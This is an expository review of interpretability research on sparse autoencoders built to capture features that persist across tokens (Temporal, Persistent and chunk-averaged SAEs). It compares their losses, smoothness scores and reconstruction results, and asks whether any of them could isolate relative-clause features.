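Many SAE features describe single words, and several groups of researchers blame this on standard SAEs encoding each token separately. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) searched a public SAE for features whose labels mention "the", and list more than 50 that fire specifically on that word. They think it more likely that standard SAEs miss broader patterns than that language models represent little beyond such local ones. They and others have since built SAEs that favour features lasting for many tokens. Such features might follow a clause, but they might also last much longer than one, or last only because of the training method.

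### What a standard SAE assumes

A standard SAE is trained to minimize a sum over tokens of a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priors in Time* that this treats the features at one token as independent of those at the next. Minimizing a sum of penalties is the same as maximizing a product of terms e^(−penalty), one per token, and a product of separate terms describes independent events.

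A feature can still stay active through a clause if the model's vectors contain its direction at every token. But training doesn't favor unbroken activity. A feature with an activation of 2 on each of the eight tokens of our relative clause adds the same penalty as one with an activation of 2 on each of eight tokens scattered across a document.

Lubana and colleagues also object to the assumption in standard SAEs that about the same number of active features is enough at every position in a text. They estimated how many dimensions are needed to describe a model's vectors at each position, and found that the number grows steadily through a text. The number stayed nearly constant in artificial comparison data whose statistics do not change over time.

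They prove that if the budget is no larger than the number of dimensions in which the vectors vary locally, an SAE with a low error must use different features for some vectors that are close together. Even if the model's representation of a clause changes only gradually, one feature might then cover "who had studied" and another "in Prague for ten years", and neither would look like a clause feature. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens, so it is a reason to look for such splits but not evidence that they are common.

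### Matching neighbouring tokens

The Temporal SAE of Bhalla and colleagues has about 16,000 features. It reserves 20% of them for high-level information and the rest for low-level information. One part of the training loss measures how well the high-level features alone rebuild the model's vector, and another measures how well all the features rebuild it together. The low-level features therefore learn to supply what the high-level ones leave out.

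A third part, the contrastive loss, applies only to the high-level features. Let z(t) be the list of their activations at token t, and let s be the cosine similarity of two lists. This is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they have no active features in common. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, training minimizes

−log [ e^s(z(t), z(t−1)) ÷ Σⱼ e^s(z(t), zⱼ) ]

The sum includes the previous token from the same text and the corresponding tokens from the other pairs in the training batch. With three pairs, if z(t) has a similarity of 0.8 with the previous token in its own text and 0.1 with the tokens from the other two pairs, the fraction is 0.50 and the loss is 0.69. If the high-level features never changed, all three similarities would be 1, the fraction would be 1/3 and the loss would be 1.10. The comparison with other texts therefore rules out the trivial solution of keeping every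 feature constant.

Bhalla and colleagues compared their SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, which have the same two groups of features but no contrastive loss. To measure smoothness, they took the largest change in each feature's activation between neighbouring tokens, divided by the change in the model's vector, and averaged over features and texts. A lower score means smoother activations.

| Model and SAE | Variance explained | High-level group | Low-level group | All features |
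|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, Temporal | 94% | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-160M, Matryoshka | 95% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Temporal | 75% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka | 75% | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The high-level features are smoother than their counterparts, but the low-level ones are rougher, and the overall scores barely change. The contrastive loss seems mainly to sort the features by smoothness.

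The score also can't distinguish a clause feature from a word detector. A feature that rises from 0 to 2 at "who", stays there, and falls back to 0 after "years" has a largest change of 2, and so does a feature that fires only on "Prague" with an activation of 2. Features that fade in and out or stay on throughout a text score best.

To find out what the features represent, Bhalla and colleagues trained classifiers on the last 20 tokens of exam questions from many subjects. The classifiers predicted each token's part of speech, the question it came from, and the question's subject. Temporal SAEs did significantly better than the other SAEs on subjects and questions, with little or no loss on parts of speech.

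The contrastive loss contributes to this. In Pythia, replacing it with a simple penalty on differences between neighbouring tokens lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points for subjects and 10 for questions. Matching each token with a random one from the preceding 25 or so instead raised accuracy by 11 points for questions but lowered it by 10 for parts of speech.

The subject and question number stay the same throughout each question, so these results are about passages. In another demonstration, the researchers joined four texts, including a letter by Darwin and an encyclopedia article about *Animal Farm*. Different high-level features were active in each text, although some kept firing in later, unrelated texts.

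The cellist sentence has 16 pairs of neighbouring tokens. A relative clause feature is active on both tokens in seven of them and changes in two, at the clause's edges. A detector of "Prague" also changes in two pairs but is never active on both tokens. A feature for the document's topic is active on both tokens in all 16 pairs. The contrastive loss therefore favours clause features over word detectors, but favours topic features over both. It treats "years" and the comma after it as a pair to be matched, just like "ten" and "years".

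### Separating what context predicts from what is new

Lubana and colleagues take a different approach, which they call Temporal Feature Analysis. It divides the model's vector at each token into two parts:

x(t) = predictable part + novel part

An attention layer computes the predictable part by mixing encodings of the earlier tokens, with weights that depend on the current vector. An SAE then encodes the remaining, novel part, which is the only part that has to be sparse. Because the weights can change from one token to the next, the predictable part can change abruptly at the end of a clause. The method still assumes that the novel parts are independent of one another, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge is also open to dispute.

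They trained it on Gemma 2 2B, where it reconstructed vectors about as well as standard SAEs. The predictable part made up 74 to 81% of the reconstruction by size, but on its own it explained only 11 to 17% of the variance, while the novel part explained 64 to 66%. So a large, fairly steady component comes from context, and most of the variation comes from the current token.

Lubana and colleagues also split the model's vectors into slow-changing and fast-changing parts with equal energy. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the similarities between tokens in each code matched those in each part.

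| Code | Match with slow changes | Match with fast changes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

Standard SAEs favour fast changes, as their critics say, but they do represent some of the slow ones.

#### Events in stories

To test on text with clear boundaries, the researchers had GPT-5 write 50 stories made up of distinct events. In the predictable part, two tokens from the same event had much more similar codes than two tokens from different events. In the novel part and in standard SAEs, similarity was generally low.

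Part of this difference could come from distance alone. Tokens in the same event are closer together, and any code that changes slowly will be more similar at nearby tokens. With two events of four tokens each, pairs from the same event average 1.7 tokens apart, and pairs from different events average four. A fairer test would compare pairs at equal distances, such as two tokens apart, with and without an event boundary between them.

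Some evidence suggests that distance is only part of the explanation. The attention weights used for the predictable part formed blocks that roughly matched smaller episodes within the stories. A simple average over recent tokens would not produce such blocks.

#### Garden-path sentences

Lubana and colleagues also tested sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb and "the old" are the people who crew the boat. When they grouped tokens by the similarity of their codes, standard SAEs tended to produce the misleading grouping, with "man" as a noun, while the predictable part produced the correct one. They then compared the average codes of the subject, verb and object in 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous versions. Only the predictable part gave consistent similarities across the two sets.

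Of these methods, this one comes closest to testing grammar within a sentence, but causal attention limits what it can show. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, but when the model reaches it, it has processed the same words as in "The old man smiled", where "man" is a noun. The code at "man" is therefore identical in the two sentences and can't be right for both. Any correction that depends on the later words has to appear on "the boat". Similarities between codes also don't identify a feature that responds to a phrase. Hanna and Mueller found individual features for competing readings in ordinary SAEs, so those SAEs can contain grammatical information even when their similarity map is misleading.

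The predictable part is also hard to divide into features that people can inspect. When Luo and colleagues retrained the method, its combined code had about 2,660 active entries per token in Pythia and 3,680 in Gemma, compared with about 20 in a standard SAE. Their version explained 62% of the variance in Gemma, versus 73% for a standard SAE. They used a different layer and half as many training tokens as Lubana and colleagues, which may account for some of the discrepancy.

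### Giving each feature a memory

The Persistent SAEs that Luo and colleagues trained let each feature carry some of its past activity forward. The encoder first computes a sparse activation a(t), as in a standard SAE. The feature's state is then

h(t) = λh(t−1) + (1 − λ)a(t)

and the decoder rebuilds the model's vector from the states. Here λ is the fraction of the old state that remains after one token, and is unrelated to the λ that sets an ordinary SAE's sparsity penalty. Each feature learns its own λ, between 0 and 0.999. Nobody has to decide in advance which features should last, as Bhalla and colleagues do with their two groups. If carrying a feature forward helps rebuild later vectors, training tends to increase its λ.

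This formula resembles the one for an LSTM cell, except that an LSTM recomputes the fraction it keeps at every word, while λ is the same at every token once training ends.

#### How long the memory lasts

If a feature receives no further activation, its state after n tokens is λⁿ times its original value. It falls to half after

half-life = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(λ)

| λ | Half-life in tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|
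| 0.13 | 0.3 | typical feature in Pythia-160M |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | higher than about 95% of features in Pythia-160M |
| 0.70 | 2.0 | slowest of the published Pythia examples |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | illustration |
| 0.918 | 8.1 | slowest of the published Gemma examples |
| 0.933 | 10 | illustration |

About 95% of the features in Pythia-160M lose more than half of their state at the next token. Only a few features in either model are likely to hold their state for the length of our eight-word relative clause. Features in larger models tend to keep more of their state, but even in Pythia-12B the median feature keeps 34% from one token to the next, a half-life of 0.6 tokens.

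Even so, the slowest features track subjects such as cosmology or high-performance cars through long passages. They must do this largely by firing repeatedly, which renews the state before it fades. In a monitoring case study, slow features also retained information about earlier text for hundreds of tokens, much longer than any half-life in the table.

The memory has little effect on reconstruction. Persistent SAEs explained 93% of the variance in Pythia and 73% in Gemma, compared with 94% and 73% for standard SAEs. But their decoder can read several hundred faded states per token. When Luo and colleagues limited it to the 20 largest, persistent SAEs explained 92.1% in Pythia and 68.9% in Gemma, slightly less than the 92.9% and 71.7% for standard SAEs under the same limit.

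#### What happens at the end of a clause

A sparse activation can't be negative, so the state h(t) is always at least λh(t−1). If λ is 0.9, the state keeps at least 90% of its value at the next token, whether or not a clause has ended. The state can drop quickly only if λ is small, which also makes its memory short.

Suppose a feature has a sparse activation of 2 on each token of our relative clause (tokens 4 to 11) and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the feature's state, which counts as active above 0.5.

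| λ | who(4) | years(11) | ,(12) | sonata(16) | Coverage | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 8/8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 8/8 | 1/9 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 1.14 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 6/8 | 6/9 |
| 0.933 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 4/8 | 6/9 |

With a half-life of 10 tokens, the feature misses the first half of the clause and stays active until the end of the sentence. Raising the threshold doesn't help. For λ = 0.9, a threshold of 1.1 stops the feature from staying active after the clause ends, but the feature then covers only "years".

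If the feature instead detected only "who", its state would fade at the same rate whether the clause had four words or forty, so it would match the clause's length only by chance.

Luo and colleagues point out that the states still adapt to a new context, because old features fade while new ones become active. This is fast enough for topics, which usually last much longer than the half-lives. A Persistent SAE could also contain a feature whose sparse activation starts and stops with a clause. But the feature would then persist because of the model's vectors, as it would in a standard SAE, and the memory would only blur where it starts and stops.

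### Averaging over longer passages

Der and colleagues average a model's vectors over one turn in a conversation, meaning a whole message from a person or the assistant, and then train an SAE to rebuild this average. Averaging largely cancels out information that changes from token to token and keeps information shared by many tokens.

These SAEs were trained on Qwen 2.5 7B. Their error was measured as a fraction of the vectors' average squared length, so an SAE that always output zeros would score 1.

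| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on averages | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Trained on single tokens | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Trained on both | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The SAE trained only on averages reconstructs single tokens less accurately than an output of all zeros would, so we can't use it to locate where in a message something occurs. But its features can describe a message as a whole. For an answer that wrongly claimed 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, it had a feature for wrong answers to such puzzles, while the ordinary SAE had only features for digits and numerical reasoning. Der and colleagues picked this example by hand, but a language model also judged that features from the SAE trained on averages generally describe messages more completely.

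A clause contributes very little to such an average. Der and colleagues' test messages average about 168 tokens, so in a message of that length, a direction present only during an eight-token clause keeps about 5% of its strength. The version trained on both is more promising because it still encodes each token and so has a token-by-token activation profile.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three types of SAE on Qwen3.5-9B, using vectors averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens from ordinary documents. Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average vector of the chunk it encodes. Cross-Chunk uses one chunk to predict the average vector of its neighbour. Because the language model processes the two chunks separately, only information their texts share, such as the subject, can help with the prediction. Joint-Chunk combines both tasks.

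Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from each SAE to find out how many represent concepts. They counted a feature as high-level if at least six of ten passages that strongly activated it shared a meaning or function that no simple rule about wording could explain. Of the Mean-Chunk features, 34.8% were high-level, compared with 17.2% in a standard SAE. Mean-Chunk also detected 66% of passages in which a writer abandons one line of reasoning for another, even without words such as "wait". Both token-level SAEs detected under 5%.

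Cross-Chunk was best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words. The correct match was among its top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for a Temporal SAE. Its features were also the most persistent, as measured by how much more often they were active in both of two neighbouring chunks than in two chunks from different documents. This measure is close to what Cross-Chunk learns to predict, and it does not cover activity within a chunk.

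Even the shortest chunk is nearly twice as long as the cellist sentence. A relative clause in one chunk also probably won't help predict the next, so Cross-Chunk is unlikely to learn to represent it.

Researchers could in principle average activations over clauses instead of messages or chunks. But they would have to mark the clauses first, so the resulting features could not show that the model itself tracks clause boundaries. Averaging would also hide how activation changes from token to token within a clause.

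### Does meaning change more slowly than grammar?

Bhalla and colleagues base their method on the idea that meaning changes smoothly through a text while syntax is local. In their example, "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy", a feature for plant biology should be active throughout, while a feature for plural nouns should fire only on particular words.

But seven of the same sentence's eleven words form a relative clause, "by which plants convert sunlight into energy". Being inside a relative clause is a grammatical property, and it lasts much longer than the meaning of "sunlight". Both meaning and grammar have some parts that change slowly and others that change quickly.

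| | Lasts for one or two words | Lasts for many words |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "Prague" is a city | the paragraph is about musicians |
| Grammar | "sonata" is a noun | the current word is inside a relative clause |

The syntax units that Lakretz and colleagues found in an LSTM stay active from a subject to its verb, so they belong in the bottom-right cell. A training method based on the assumption that grammatical features change quickly may put such a unit in the wrong group, or encourage researchers to look for it in the wrong group.

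The classifiers that Bhalla and colleagues trained don't show whether persistence matters more than the distinction between meaning and grammar, because they used parts of speech to represent syntax, and a part of speech belongs to one word. Even so, part-of-speech information was equally spread between the high-level and low-level features. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to how the two groups share the work of reconstruction, but it means that the high-level group is not purely semantic. A better test would be to train classifiers on each group separately to predict whether a word is inside a relative clause. If persistence matters more, the high-level group should do well.

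### Is the smoothness in the model?

The contrastive loss directly encourages similarity between neighbouring tokens, and the state of a Persistent SAE is a running average. Both would make features look smoother even if the language model had no tendency to preserve information, so it is unclear how much of the smoothness comes from the model's vectors.

Luo and colleagues took the 1% of features with the highest λ and applied the smoothness score of Bhalla and colleagues, where lower means smoother, to the states and the sparse activations separately. The states scored 0.047 in Pythia and 0.034 in Gemma. The sparse activations of the same features scored 0.206 and 0.263, rougher than a standard SAE at 0.13 to 0.15. So the smoothness comes from the averaging, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge.

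In a text of four sentences on different subjects, the cosine similarity between states of these features was 0.57 higher within a sentence than across sentences. For the sparse activations, the difference was only 0.03.

Smoothness can also depend on details of training. When Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAE on Pythia, the high-level features scored 0.18 and the low-level ones 0.11, the reverse of what Bhalla and colleagues reported. On Gemma, the two teams' results agreed. Luo and colleagues also found that the signals of high-level and low-level features did not clearly differ in how long they lasted in the model's vectors.

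Other results show that the training method can't impose just any timescale. Luo and colleagues took a standard SAE for Gemma and gave every feature a λ of 0.9 without retraining the encoder. The variance explained fell from 73% to 25%, and retraining the decoder raised it only to 33%. This suggests that the model's vectors are not equally compatible with long memories for all features. When all the features in a Persistent SAE for Pythia had to share one λ, training lowered it to about 0.04, which gives the features almost no memory.

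The learned values are also stable. From five different starting points, the median λ in Pythia ended up between 0.134 and 0.142. Features with a higher λ kept more of their signal in the model's vectors, on the persistence measure that Luo and colleagues first applied to standard SAEs. The training method therefore seems to pick up real differences between directions in the model.

The method also changes which features the SAE learns, and a further control shows that adding memory to existing features is not enough. Luo and colleagues kept the encoder of the standard SAE fixed and let each feature learn its own λ. Reconstruction was as good as before, but the slowest 1% of features scored only 0.55 or 0.56 at identifying the subject of a text, compared with 0.80 for the slowest 1% of a Persistent SAE. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1.

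The model's vectors thus contain information that persists across tokens, but the training method largely determines how that information is divided into features and how smooth those features look. Training the same SAEs on a language model with random weights would be a useful control. Skrill and Norman-Haignere found that earlier words had almost no lasting influence in an untrained GPT-2, so any smooth features there would have to come from the SAE's training or from repetition in the text.

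### Using these methods to look for clauses

The methods differ in whether they could isolate a clause at all, and researchers have tested them mainly on much longer stretches of text.

| Method | Could a feature start and stop with a clause? | What the main tests follow |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | yes, although the contrastive loss favours longer features | subjects and passages |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, predictable part | the code as a whole could, but it has thousands of active entries | events, and phrases in short sentences |
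| Persistent SAE, state | only with a small λ | subjects |
| Persistent SAE, sparse activation | yes, as in a standard SAE | words and short expressions |
| Turn-averaged SAE | no, unless it also encodes single tokens | messages |
| Chunk-level SAEs | no | passages and documents |

Temporal SAEs are probably the most practical starting point, because they have individual features, one activation per token and no fixed rate of decay. One could run them on paragraphs about a single subject that contain relative clauses of 4 to 20 words, and compute coverage and leakage for each high-level feature. High leakage would indicate a topic feature, and low coverage of the longer clauses would indicate a feature that only detects "who".

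Bhalla and colleagues suggest extending their method to separate groups of features for books, paragraphs, sentences and tokens. A group for sentences would be closer to the right scale, but it would still need a way to treat a pair of tokens differently when a clause ends between them. The obvious change to Persistent SAEs is to let λ depend on the current token, as in an LSTM, so that the state could drop at "played". But the SAE might learn to find the end of the clause by itself, so researchers would need to check that the language model's own vectors also mark the boundary.
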